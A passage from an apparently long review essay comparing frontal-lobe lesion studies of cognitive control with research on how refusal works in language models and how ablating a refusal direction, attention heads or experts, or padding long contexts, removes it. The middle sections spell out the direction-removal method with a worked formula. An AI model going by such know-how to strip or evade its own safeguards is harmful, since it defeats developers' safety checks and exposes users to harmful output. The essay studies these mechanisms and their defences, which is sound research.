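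*Model-based lesion mapping of cognitive control using the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* (Gläscher, Adolphs and Tranel, 2019) analysed the test results of 328 patients with a model of how people learn the sorting rule. The model gives each person changing weights for colour, shape and number, and four fixed traits that describe how they respond to feedback and choose a card. Only one trait, how far the weights shift after the word "wrong", was associated with damage in a particular place. That damage was on the right side of the prefrontal cortex, mostly in the white matter (the bundles of fibres that connect regions), and largely overlapped with the damage linked to perseveration.

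These patients received the correction, but it had too little effect on what they did next. A controller could fail in the same way if its detector works but its connection passes on too weak a signal. However, the trait's value was inferred from a model and correlated closely with another trait, how consistently a person chooses, so the data may not clearly separate weak feedback from erratic choice.

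*White matter disconnection of left multiple demand network*, the study of 643 patients that linked prefrontal damage to Stroop performance, is mainly about damage to the connections. It used maps of the fibres in healthy brains to calculate how many of the fibres serving each of 360 cortical regions would pass through a patient's lesion. A model then used these scores to predict how well the patient would do on a trail-making test, in which people join numbers and letters in alternating order. The scores also predicted Stroop results in patients whose data were not used to build the model, which suggests that the two tests share something that depends on these connections.

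Disconnection predicted performance better than total lesion size. It also predicted performance better than a measure based on which regions tend to be active together, though that measure's errors were only 3 to 7 per cent larger. Damage to the left hemisphere mattered most, whereas the puzzle and card-sorting studies point to the right hemisphere. This may be partly because trail-making and the Stroop task use letters and words. Cipolotti and colleagues also excluded patients with marked language problems, which probably removed many people with large lesions on the left.

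Maps of connections need particular caution. In *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) examined a popular method that finds which regions are usually active in step with the damaged area in healthy brains, then averages the results across patients. They showed that the method keeps reproducing the general features of the healthy data, whatever lesions go in. When they replaced a set of real lesions with randomly placed ones, the new maps typically correlated at 0.75 or more with the original. This criticism largely does not apply to the white-matter study, which used physical fibres and tested its predictions on new patients. But that study also used healthy people's wiring in place of each patient's own.

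### When objects set off actions

In some patients, the loss of control is obvious without statistics. In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described people with frontal damage who used whatever objects he put within their reach, which he called utilisation behaviour. When handed a glass for no reason, they used it, whereas a healthy person asks what to do with it.

*Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014) reviews reported cases of patients who use objects just because they see them. In some patients, a whole setting can trigger the behavior. One former teacher, brought into a lecture room with a board and pens, began to teach the doctors. These actions are skilled and complete, unlike the grasping reflex that frontal damage can also cause. The patients do not find their actions odd and will say that they wanted to do them, unlike people with alien hand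 syndrome, who complain that the hand moves by itself. So a patient's own account is a poor guide to whether control has failed.

The best-known explanation, by Norman and Shallice, resembles a generator with a separate controller. Familiar objects activate practised routines, and in ordinary situations the strongest routine controls behaviour. When the situation is new or ambiguous, a supervisory system strengthens some routines and inhibits others. If damage removes this system, the sight of scissors may be enough to make the patient start cutting. The patient is then like a language model without a controller, responding to whatever is in front of them in the most practised way.

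The cases that Iaccarino and colleagues collected involve damage to several parts of the brain, whereas one might expect damage in a single place if there were a single supervisor. The affected areas include the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes, the cingulate cortex, the supplementary motor area, and the thalamus and caudate nucleus, which lie deep below the cortex. In one patient, the damage was to white matter beneath the left frontal lobe. These cases fit a controller spread over many regions, but they fit equally well with a compact controller that depends on long connections, any of which a lesion could cut. Most of the reports describe one or two patients, too few to choose between these explanations.

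Whether utilisation behaviour appears also depends on how the examiner tests for it. Shallice and colleagues worried that patients might take an offered object as an invitation to use it, so they left objects on the desk while the patient did something else. Besnard and colleagues tried this method on 60 patients, 30 of them with frontal damage, and saw no utilisation behaviour. Offering the objects produced it in 3 of the 30 frontal patients. It appeared in 12 of the 30 when the examiner suddenly uncovered objects while the patient was describing an everyday activity. Some apparent loss of control may therefore be a misjudgement of what the examiner wants, and Besnard and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind.

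They also found that frontal patients who depended on their surroundings in this way did about as well on standard executive tests as those who did not. The two groups differed only in how long they took to complete the Stroop test.

### Failures that standard tests miss

In 1991 Shallice and Burgess gave three patients with frontal damage a list of errands to do in a shopping street while following a set of rules. The patients had generally done well on conventional tests of executive control, including card sorting, but they did very badly at the errands.

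Smith and colleagues ran this kind of task indoors. They asked 32 patients with damage in various parts of the brain and 30 healthy people to imagine a job interview at a hotel. The participants had nine minutes to try three kinds of paperwork, none of which they could finish, and had to divide the time as evenly as they could. A clock on the table faced away from them, but they could turn it round whenever they liked. The deviations from the ideal three minutes per job added up to 335 seconds for the patients and 158 for the healthy group. When asked what to do in short stories of everyday situations, the patients chose a wrong answer 17 per cent of the time and the healthy group 12 per cent.

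In another task, the researchers varied how long people had been doing one thing before a small cue told them to switch. Healthy people were no slower to switch after twelve trials of the same task than after four, but the patients were about two thirds of a second slower after twelve. Being absorbed in one activity apparently made it harder for them to respond to a signal to change. This is somewhat like goal neglect, in which people fail to act on a rule they can still state.

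Lower fluid intelligence did not explain these deficits, although earlier studies had found that it largely explains patients' difficulties with card sorting and other classical tests. The deficits were also mostly unrelated to one another, and the worst-affected patients had damage in widely different places. Smith and colleagues doubt that everyday tasks use any special control process. They think such tasks combine so many processes that damage almost anywhere can disrupt them. This is plausible, because ten independent processes that each work 98 per cent of the time will all work together only about 82 per cent of the time.

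With only 32 patients, however, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate link. The correlation between damage to the multiple demand network and performance on the hotel task was 0.23, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5. It is safer to conclude that a person can pass short tests with clear instructions and still fail when a task is long and leaves the planning to them. Developers who test a controller only on single requests could miss the same kind of failure, which would matter most for agents that work through many steps.

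### What lesion studies can and cannot show

A brain scan can show that a region is active during a task, but that activity may be incidental. *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* (Moore, Demeyere and colleagues, 2023) explains that damage gives better evidence that the task needs the region. This is why findings from 16 patients could cast doubt on the idea of a brake in a way that scans of healthy volunteers could not.

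Strokes and tumours don't follow the boundaries between the regions researchers study, though. A stroke damages whatever tissue the blocked artery supplied, so neighbouring regions tend to be damaged together, and no statistical method can separate the effects of two regions if this always happens. Many of the patients whom Choo and colleagues tested also had damage to the anterior insula, which lies next to the right inferior frontal gyrus and is also active during stopping. The researchers argue that the insula responds too late to explain their results, but they rely on recordings from people other than these patients. Large lesions are also hard to interpret because they are more likely to include any region that matters for stopping, along with many irrelevant ones.

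Patients also recover, and the brain may reorganise as they do. In the group with right inferior frontal damage, the median time since injury was about 20 years, and three of the 16 had acquired their lesions during development. *Hierarchical Organization of Bilateral Prefrontal‐Basal Ganglia Circuits for Response Inhibition Control* (2025) cites evidence that the left side of the brain can compensate for damage to this region on the right, and that damage to its counterpart on the left can itself impair stopping. A test given decades after an injury measures what the rest of the brain can do without the damaged region, so it may be weak evidence of what that region did before.

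Researchers rarely know how well a patient would have scored before the injury. Cipolotti and colleagues estimated their patients' earlier ability from a reading test and compared them with healthy people of similar background. Ablating part of a language model avoids this problem and the problem of recovery, because researchers can still compare the result with the intact model.

Redundancy can hide what a part does, in both brains and models. Suppose either of two brain regions can start the stopping process, and each is damaged in 20 of 100 patients, independently of the other. Only about four patients will have damage to both regions, and only they will be unable to stop. Of the 20 patients with damage to one of the regions, about 16 will stop normally, so a researcher who looks at that region alone may well conclude that it has little to do with stopping. An engineer who switches off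 one component of a model and sees no change can make the same mistake.

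## Removing refusal-related parts from language models

### A single direction

Ordinary chat models have no part designed for refusing, but researchers can remove candidate parts and see whether refusal disappears. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Unmodified, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. They refused far fewer when the researchers removed just one direction from each model's activations. Adding the direction made models refuse even harmless requests, such as one for a list of the health benefits of yoga.

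To find each model's direction, the researchers ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference points from a typical harmless request to a typical harmful one.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with harmless requests averaging (1, 1) and harmful ones (5, 4). The difference is (4, 3), which has a length of 5, so the direction scaled to a length of one is r = (0.8, 0.6). Removing it from an activation x means measuring how far x extends along r and subtracting that much:

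x′ = x − (x · r) r

The harmful average extends 5 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 6.4 along r, and subtracting 6.4 × r leaves (−0.12, 0.16). The harmless average extends 1.4 along r, and subtracting 1.4 × r leaves the same point, so later layers receive the same values for both averages. Differences at right angles to r remain, so a harmful request that starts at (5, 5) ends at (−0.6, 0.8), away from the point the two averages share.

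In a model with 5,120 numbers per activation, this operation leaves 5,119 dimensions untouched, which helps explain why the altered models still wrote fluently and did about as well as before on most tests. The operation deletes a signal wherever it appears but, unlike a brain lesion, leaves the components that produce the signal in place. The result is compatible with the finding of Zong and colleagues that refusal depends on weights spread through the model, because a signal can be easy to delete even when many scattered components contribute to it.

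The 2024 paper already contained early evidence that refusal may not depend on one direction alone. With the direction removed, the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 model answered 80 per cent of a set of harmful requests, but only 23 per cent when the prompt began with the developer's standard instructions. For the 70-billion-weight version, the figures were 63 and 4 per cent. Qwen models answered about three quarters of the requests either way. Arditi and colleagues found that the content of the instructions did not seem to explain this difference between the models, even though Llama-2's contain explicit safety rules and Qwen's do not. Llama-2 apparently had another mechanism for refusal that its instructions could activate.

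### From one direction to several

A difference of averages picks up everything that distinguishes the two groups of prompts, including features unrelated to refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead searched for directions that controlled refusal while changing the model's answers to harmless requests as little as possible. Removing these directions did less damage to the model's other abilities, so the earlier method had evidently deleted more than refusal. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, removing the 2024 direction lowered one model's score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the new direction lowered it only to 56.7.

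Wollschläger and colleagues also found many such directions in each model, arranged in a cone. In two dimensions, such a cone is the wedge between two directions at right angles, and every direction inside the wedge also controls refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the effect weakened as they added dimensions, especially in smaller models.

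A cone with several dimensions may still reflect a single refusal mechanism. Two directions can be at right angles and still interact, because each layer transforms the signals it receives. When the researchers removed one direction early in a model, another at right angles to it became weaker in later layers. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either left the other as strong as before at every layer. Several directions passed this stricter test, and removing a number of them together weakened refusal more than removing one, as one would expect if they belonged to different mechanisms.

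This is good evidence that refusal doesn't depend on a single mechanism, but the number of mechanisms remains uncertain. The researchers trained all their directions to produce the same set of refusals and answers, which may have made the directions more alike than the model's own mechanisms are. Searching for directions by their effect can also find ones that the model rarely uses. To check this, the researchers showed that changing a prompt's wording could weaken one of the independent directions, so at least that one responds to text as well as to an experimenter's direct intervention.

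Models refuse for many reasons besides harm, for example because a question is too vague or asks for something the model can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the angles between these directions were typically about 53 to 66 degrees (cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6). The directions for refusals on grounds of safety or content policy were more similar to one another than to those for refusals of vague or impossible requests.

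The directions still have much in common. When Joad and colleagues removed a single direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal, the models answered between 70 and 87 per cent of the test prompts they had previously refused, depending on the model. In Gemma, removing a direction taken from a single kind never changed more than 14 per cent. Geometry partly explains the difference. If all the directions were equally long and every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.5, their average would have a similarity of about 0.74 with each of them, so removing it would delete more of each kind of refusal than removing the direction for any other kind.

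The results of removing only the main safety direction are harder to interpret. The researchers write that this made safety refusals collapse but left 30 to 50 per cent of refusals of vague, impossible or humanising requests in place. In their pooled results for harmful prompts, however, it changed only 2 to 14 per cent of refusals. The evidence for a shared core is therefore stronger than the evidence for a clear division between safety refusals and other refusals.

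### Recognising harm without refusing

The direction that Arditi and colleagues removed separates harmful requests from harmless ones and also refused requests from answered ones, because their models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. Distinguishing harmfulness from refusal requires cases where the two differ, so Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that models answered and harmless ones that they refused. They examined the activations at the last token of the user's request and slightly later, after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn.

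At the earlier point, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, and at the later one by whether the model was going to refuse. A harmful request that the model went on to answer could therefore be grouped with other harmful requests at first and with answered requests a few tokens later.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things. They gave models harmless requests, each followed by a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". They conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of harm, and that the refusal direction changes only how likely it is to refuse.

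The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing than the result for the refusal direction. A direction that merely encouraged refusal would not make a model say "Certainly", so the harmfulness direction must represent something else. But "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a typical way to begin a refusal. If the refusal direction only promotes refusing words, the model would still answer "No" even if its judgement of the request had changed. A reader raised a related objection when the researchers posted a summary online, and the researchers agreed that the refusal direction might produce refusing words without any deeper decision to decline.

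Other work supports the distinction between recognising harm and refusing. *HARC* (2026) presents a training method that ties the two signals together, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal. It reports that the two directions are almost at right angles in the layer where they differ most. For some disguised requests, both signals were weak or mismatched while the model read the prompt and became strong only after it had started to answer, too late for it to refuse. In the stop-signal task, this would correspond to a stopping process that starts but finishes too late to prevent the response. In the trigger failures that Ifebi and colleagues found in some less-resourced languages, the harm signal was too weak along the refusal direction to start the stopping process.

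Even a model without a purpose-built controller thus seems to have something like a detector and an actuator, with an unreliable connection between them. The detector may also be more robust than the actuator. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues report that training models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their internal representation of harm. In one model, a classifier based on this representation was correct on 75 per cent of persuasively worded requests, compared with 18 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect harmful content.

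It is unclear whether this signal represents harm as people understand it. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied between categories of risk, while the refusal direction was more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an analysis of an open language model, also found no single direction for all kinds of harm. It warns that such directions can depend on wording and sentence structure, a weakness Wang and colleagues also found in probes.

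### Do a few attention heads carry safety?

Unlike directions, which describe signals, attention heads are components that an engineer can switch off. A head that finds the dangerous part of a request could plausibly be essential to refusing it. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports such heads in a Llama-2 model with 1,024 heads. Disabling the one head that most affected the response to each harmful request raised the share of requests that the model answered from 4 to 64 per cent. In Vicuna, a model built from the same original, the share rose from 27 to 55 per cent.

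The effect of disabling a head depends heavily on the method. In the experiment above, they made the head attend equally to all earlier tokens, so it still passed information on but could no longer select what mattered. They also tried shrinking the head's output almost to nothing. They tested both methods on groups of one to five heads chosen to work across a whole set of requests. The first method raised the share of harmful answers by an average of 63 to 68 percentage points, and the second raised it by 0 to 2 points.

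A likely explanation is that the rest of the model can compensate for a silenced head but is disrupted by one that passes on a blurred signal. Zhou and colleagues suggest that redundancy in the model hides the importance of some silenced heads. However, the two methods also identified largely different heads as important, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the method.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, did get a large effect by silencing heads. They ranked heads by how strongly each one's output pointed along the refusal direction, then silenced up to 200 of them. Silencing a moderate number made several models much more likely to give harmful answers. The heads they found most important were in the middle and later layers, whereas those Zhou and colleagues identified were mainly in early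 layers.

In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) silenced up to 20 of the attention heads that attended most to the developer's instructions in each of three models. This had almost no effect, changing at most one refusal per model.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers chose different heads and removed different numbers of them. A head that attends to the developer's instructions may not be the one that turns a harmful request into a refusal. A head whose output points along the refusal direction contributes more directly to the refusal, so silencing it should matter more. In a model with 1,024 heads, 50 heads are about 5 per cent of the total and 200 are nearly 20 per cent, which is more than "a few". When removing 20 heads makes no difference but removing many more does, the simplest explanation is that the model has spare capacity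 that eventually runs out.

Large ablations may also stop a model from refusing by damaging it so much that it no longer understands the request. Huang and colleagues saw signs of general damage in one Qwen model. It never replied that it was not sure what the user meant when 50 heads were silenced, but it did so 36 per cent of the time with 150 silenced and 46 per cent with 200. Zhou and colleagues found that removing more than about three heads could produce nonsense, which they did not count as a harmful answer. A falling refusal rate is therefore informative only if the model still performs normally on other tasks.

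In the same 2024 study, Zhou and colleagues gave the safety-trained Llama-2 model the attention weights it had before safety training, and it stayed nearly as safe. Similarly, Zong and colleagues restored far more refusals by copying MLP weights than by copying attention weights. Heads probably learn to pick out the relevant information during general training, and safety training mostly changes what other parts of the model do with it. This would explain how refusal can depend on a head that hasn't learned anything about refusing.

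Huang and colleagues also proposed a remedy. They trained models further on 256 harmful instructions while switching off a random half of the heads at each step, so that the models could not rely on any small group of heads. Afterwards, silencing heads did much less damage. Four kinds of attack had previously succeeded 38 to 100 per cent of the time. After the training, they mostly produced harmful answers 0 to 4 per cent of the time, although one model still gave them 21 per cent of the time under one attack. Refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

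The drop is impressive, but the main comparison was with models that had received no extra training. Some of the gain may come from seeing 256 more examples of how to handle harmful requests. Training a version on the same examples with all its heads switched on would show how much. The slower decline when heads are removed is better evidence that the training spread refusal across more heads.

### Heads that suppress refusal

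If a model contains components that work against refusal, removing them should make it safer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that do this in reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They trained a probe to estimate from the activations how likely a model was to refuse, and applied it at every token of the reasoning. In poorly behaved models, the estimate rose as the model worked through a harmful request and stayed about as high as in well-behaved models, then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer.

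Yin and colleagues traced the fall in refusal to the outputs of a small number of attention heads, mostly in deeper layers. Silencing about 3 per cent of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10 per cent. The two models with detailed baselines had started at 19 to 38 per cent, depending on the model and the test.

These models appear to build up a tendency to refuse and then lose it, whereas in the trigger failures of patients with right inferior frontal damage, the stopping process seems never to have started. In a system with a controller, the detector could work perfectly and the trigger could fire, but the system would still fail if something downstream cancelled the restraint, so a better detector would not help much.

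The probe may have learned to recognise dangerous topics as well as refusals, because its examples of refusal came from harmful prompts and its examples of normal answers came from ordinary conversations. That would help explain why its estimate of the model's inclination to refuse stays high while the model reasons about a harmful request. It would not easily explain why the estimate falls suddenly at the end, when the topic has not changed. The effect of silencing the heads does not depend on what the probe measures.

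The researchers do not recommend removing heads as a practical fix, because the same heads may serve other tasks and models can partly compensate for an ablation. Instead, they used the size of the fall to choose training examples. Training on 700 examples reduced harmful answers to between 3 and 6 per cent, compared with 1 to 2.5 per cent for the full set of 40,000. If a small amount of training can do this, the models probably already had most of what they needed to refuse.

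### Where reasoning models decide to refuse

An ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse by the time it writes the first words of its reply. A reasoning model could decide before it starts to reason, at any point during the reasoning, or at the end. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested these possibilities by having four models write several chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts, then several answers for each chain. If a model decided before it began to reason, answers from different chains would vary no more than answers from the same chain.

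In all four models, answers varied less when the researchers held the chain of thought fixed. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they hardly varied. The written reasoning therefore affects the decision, at least for prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Many other prompts led to a refusal every time, and for those the method cannot show when the model decided.

For 32 prompts per model, the researchers then fixed the model's reasoning in place one sentence at a time and let the model complete the rest. They chose prompts where the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning. In a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. For one harmful request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same sentences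 had broadly similar effects in a second model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so both models may have inherited this sensitivity from DeepSeek-R1.

GPT-OSS-20B settled on an outcome more gradually. Its developer trained it to reason about written safety policies, while the developers of the imitating models describe no such training. This may be why its reasoning seems to influence the outcome more, but the models also differ in size, design and general training, and one model is not enough to establish the cause.

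An early decision can be reconciled with the late fall that Yin and colleagues observed, even though both groups studied the same small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The opening sentence may determine how the reasoning will end, while the activations show the outcome clearly only when the model turns from reasoning to answering. If so, a monitor that tracked the probe's estimate would indicate no danger for most of the chain, although the first sentence had already made a harmful answer likely. Testing this would require applying the probe to chains that differ only in their opening sentence.

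Yamaguchi and colleagues also removed a refusal direction from each of the four models. All of them then complied with harmful requests more often, but the effect was less reliable than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30 per cent. Refusal in these models seems more entangled with their general abilities, which makes it harder to remove cleanly and would also make it harder for a developer to replace.

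### Experts as candidates for removal

GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model. Removing a direction from its activations deletes a signal that any expert may contribute to, so researchers can't use this method to tell whether refusal depends on a few experts. They have to switch off the experts themselves. Experts are convenient to ablate because the model already runs without most of them on any given token.

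However, refusals can drop for more than one reason. Suppose the tokens of harmful chemistry questions go mainly to three experts, and refusals drop when an engineer switches those three off. The experts might produce refusals, or they might do the chemistry processing that the model needs to identify what the question is about. Testing the model on harmless chemistry questions would help to show which. If it still answers them well, the experts are more likely to matter for refusal in particular. If its answers get worse, it may have stopped refusing because it can no longer interpret the question. The router also sends a switched-off expert's tokens to the next-best expert, which may do part of the same job, so switching an expert off may understate its role.

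If refusal turned out to depend on a few experts, developers could adapt the training that Huang and colleagues used for attention heads, switching experts off at random while training the model to refuse. The model should then lose refusals more slowly as experts are removed. The same training could make it harder for a developer to remove dangerous knowledge by deleting the experts that hold it, because the model would be more likely to store copies elsewhere.

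### What ablation can show about an undesigned controller

A developer who builds a controller gives each part an intended function, and an ablation tests whether the part performs it. For instance, switching off the actuator should stop the system from refusing but leave the detector's readings unchanged. Nobody designed separate parts for refusal in an ordinary chat model, so the researcher has to guess what they are. Choosing to look for a direction in the model's activations, an attention head or an expert limits what the experiment can find.

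If a model stops refusing after an ablation, its refusals depended on the removed part in that state and on those prompts. This doesn't show that the part made the decision, since deleting any step between reading a request and writing a refusal would have the same effect. If the model still refuses, redundancy may be hiding the part's role, as it can after brain damage. Removing several parts together can reveal this, but 1,024 attention heads form more than half a million pairs, so researchers can test only some of the larger groups.

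Ablation can remove refusal from many open chat models, even though refusal isn't located in one part of the weights. Spreading refusal across many components offers little protection if they all write to a signal that someone can delete in one step. A purpose-built controller could have the same weakness if its output reached the generator along a single direction. Most of these experiments used models from 2023 to 2025 with fewer than 20 billion weights, so the details may differ in the largest current systems. The test needs so little compute that any developer could run it on a controller before relying on it.

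## Load: control when people and models have much to keep in mind

Load leaves the person or model intact, unlike ablation, which removes part of a model, so a failure under load shows that control can break down without damage. Deployed models are often under load because they work through long documents while following pages of instructions.

### Rules that people remember but do not follow

Goal neglect is the failure to act on a rule that one can still state. It is typical of patients with major frontal damage, but *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (Duncan, Schramm and colleagues, 2012) reports plenty of it in people chosen to represent the normal range of ability. The 88 participants did two computer tasks, each with five rules about which key to press depending on what was on the screen. Before starting, they had to say how they would respond in every situation, and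 the experimenters corrected and questioned them until they made no mistakes. A new picture then appeared every 2.3 seconds.

The researchers counted a rule as neglected if a participant responded correctly on fewer than a quarter of the trials where it applied. Participants neglected 28 per cent of the rules. In 65 per cent of those cases, they still recalled the rule correctly at the end of the task, so they knew but did not follow nearly one rule in five. The cut-off is arbitrary, and because the task was fast, some people may have tried to apply a rule but run out of time.

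Load here is, unusually, the number of rules people have been given rather than the number they are using. In earlier experiments, Duncan and colleagues found that people neglect a rule more often when the instructions describe a larger number of other rules, even if they know they can ignore those for the time being. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* reports a similar result. Participants learned either two rules or four, and a cue showed which one to apply at each moment. They missed more targets when they had learned four, although they never had to apply more than one at a time.

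To explain this, Duncan and colleagues propose that people turn instructions into a mental control program, which specifies what to do and when. If the instructions are complex, a rule can drop out of the program while the person still remembers the words. In support, they found that how well people followed the rules correlated at 0.57 with fluid intelligence, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for four ordinary memory tests. The correlation stayed the same when they excluded rules that people had forgotten. *Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials* is also compatible with this account, because harder instructions did not detectably weaken the activity patterns that represent a rule in part of the prefrontal cortex. This null result is weak evidence, but it suggests that the errors come from applying the rule and not from storing it.

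### Memory load and distraction

Other researchers load people's memory with something unrelated to the task and measure how well they ignore distractions. *Beyond perceptual load and dilution* (de Fockert, 2013) describes the original experiment of this kind. Participants classified written names as pop stars or politicians while ignoring a face beside each name. They also had to remember five digits, which were either in sequence (easy) or in random order (hard). People were slower when the face was from the other category, such as Bill Clinton's face beside Elton John's name, than when the face matched the name. The difference was 46 milliseconds with the easy digits and 78 with the hard ones.

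de Fockert then combined 49 experiments. Distraction increased under memory load in 35 of them and decreased in 14, and the average effect was small (r = 0.202). But that average is misleading, because the typical effect was fairly large in both directions, at about 0.48. Load evidently makes distraction much worse in some experiments and much better in others.

The effect of a memory load depends partly on what people are remembering and what task they are doing. Remembering a set of letters makes it harder to concentrate on the meaning of a coloured word and ignore its colour. When the task is to name the colour, the same load makes the word easier to ignore, presumably because it occupies the capacity that would otherwise process the word. This doesn't explain every case, because remembering digits can also make people more distractible when they are judging size or touch.

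A rival theory holds that load generally protects people from distraction, because a harder task makes them concentrate more and leaves less attention for anything else. *The effect of working memory load on interference inhibition* (Chen, 2026) supports this view with an experiment on 39 people, about half of them table tennis players. Participants reported which way an arrow pointed while ignoring its position on the screen. A misleading position slowed them by 47 milliseconds during an easy memory task and by 31 during a hard one. However, they answered the memory question before seeing the arrow in the easy condition and after seeing it in the hard one, so the conditions differed in more than load.

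In *Semantic Stroop interference is modulated by the availability of executive resources* (Sulpizio, Spinelli and Scaltritti, 2024), a memory task slowed people by more than 100 milliseconds but did not detectably change how much, overall, a word's meaning interfered with naming its colour. In the second of two pairs of experiments, interference without load was concentrated in the slowest responses, where it reached 17 milliseconds. With load, it was about the same at every speed and never more than 5 milliseconds. The researchers take this to mean that load weakened people's preparation for the task throughout, though they acknowledge that weaker preparation should have produced larger effects. All this work makes it fairly clear that memory and control share some capacity in people, but not that a busy memory always makes control worse.

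### Long contexts and refusal

The simplest way to load a language model is to give it more text. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful and harmless tasks for AI agents. With random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to about 40 per cent. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80 per cent to about 10 per cent according to the abstract, or to half its original level according to the results section. GPT-5's rate stayed high, and DeepSeek-V3.1's changed little until the input approached the maximum length the model can accept.

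These shifts may have little to do with control. Over the same range, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 per cent, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. A model that has lost track of its task might refuse, or fail to refuse, for reasons unrelated to harm. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of the extra refusals. The effects of large ablations are hard to interpret for the same reason.

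*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) separated understanding from refusal more carefully. It tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests hidden in long texts. In one version, the text contained the whole request. In the others, it contained only parts, which the model had to combine to work out what the user wanted. Every version ended with a neutral question. With 64,000 tokens of text, the models' average safety score was 95 per cent when the request was explicit and between 40 and 45 per cent when they had to infer it.

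Having to infer the aim lowered scores more than the length of the text did. With no surrounding text, the models scored 100 per cent on explicit requests but only 52 to 60 per cent on inferred ones, a drop of 40 to 48 percentage points. The long text lowered scores by another 12 to 15 points. Models also differed greatly. With the longest texts, GPT-5.2 scored 75 to 82 per cent on inferred aims, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 2 to 14 per cent and only 55 per cent even on explicit requests.

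The models could apparently find and combine the parts, because they accurately reconstructed harmless requests split up in the same way. When models spent more effort on reasoning, they refused more often, partly because they recognised the harm more often. This suggests that many of the failures occurred because the model worked out what the user wanted without judging whether it was acceptable. Goal neglect is different, because the person can say what they should be doing. But since models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, some of these models may have registered the harm and answered anyway.

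### Many instructions at once

A closer counterpart to the experiments of Duncan and colleagues is to vary the number of rules. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models to write short texts under 1 to 12 rules, such as a fixed number of paragraphs or a ban on one letter. A program checked every rule, so the results do not depend on anyone's judgement. The average chance that a model followed any particular rule fell gradually with the number of rules, k:

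chance per rule = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

For eight rules, this comes to about 41 per cent, but the models followed all eight in only 5.7 per cent of cases. Even the best model, GPT-5.5, followed all the rules less than half the time once there were seven.

Most of this collapse would happen even if adding rules did not make each one harder to follow. A model that followed each rule 90 per cent of the time, however many others there were, would satisfy all eight only 43 per cent of the time. The effect of load is the gradual fall, from 72 to 41 per cent, in the chance of following any one rule.

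Vasileva found that breaking one rule barely affected the chance of breaking another, and concluded that failures accumulate and that particular rules do not clash. If every model matched the average, following each rule 41 per cent of the time independently of the others, it would follow all eight less than once in a thousand attempts. The true figure is over 70 times higher, probably because a few strong models account for most of the successes. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) likewise found that the models best at following individual instructions were also best at following all of them together.

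Rules about paragraphs and letters differ in difficulty, which makes it hard to say how many a model can handle. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, therefore used rules that were all alike, each requiring the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, could handle about 37 or 38 such rules while making 95 per cent of the replacements correctly. When the text was as dense as possible with words to replace, the model could handle only 18 or 19. So even under these artificial conditions, the number of rules a model can handle depends on how often they apply.

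Newer models can handle more, but they have limits too. Kutomanov reviews a 2025 test in which models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best of 20 models included 68 per cent of them. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models in that test held steady at first, then declined sharply past a certain number of instructions. A developer who keeps adding rules to an agent's instructions might therefore see no problem until shortly before control fails.

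### Rules that models can restate but do not follow

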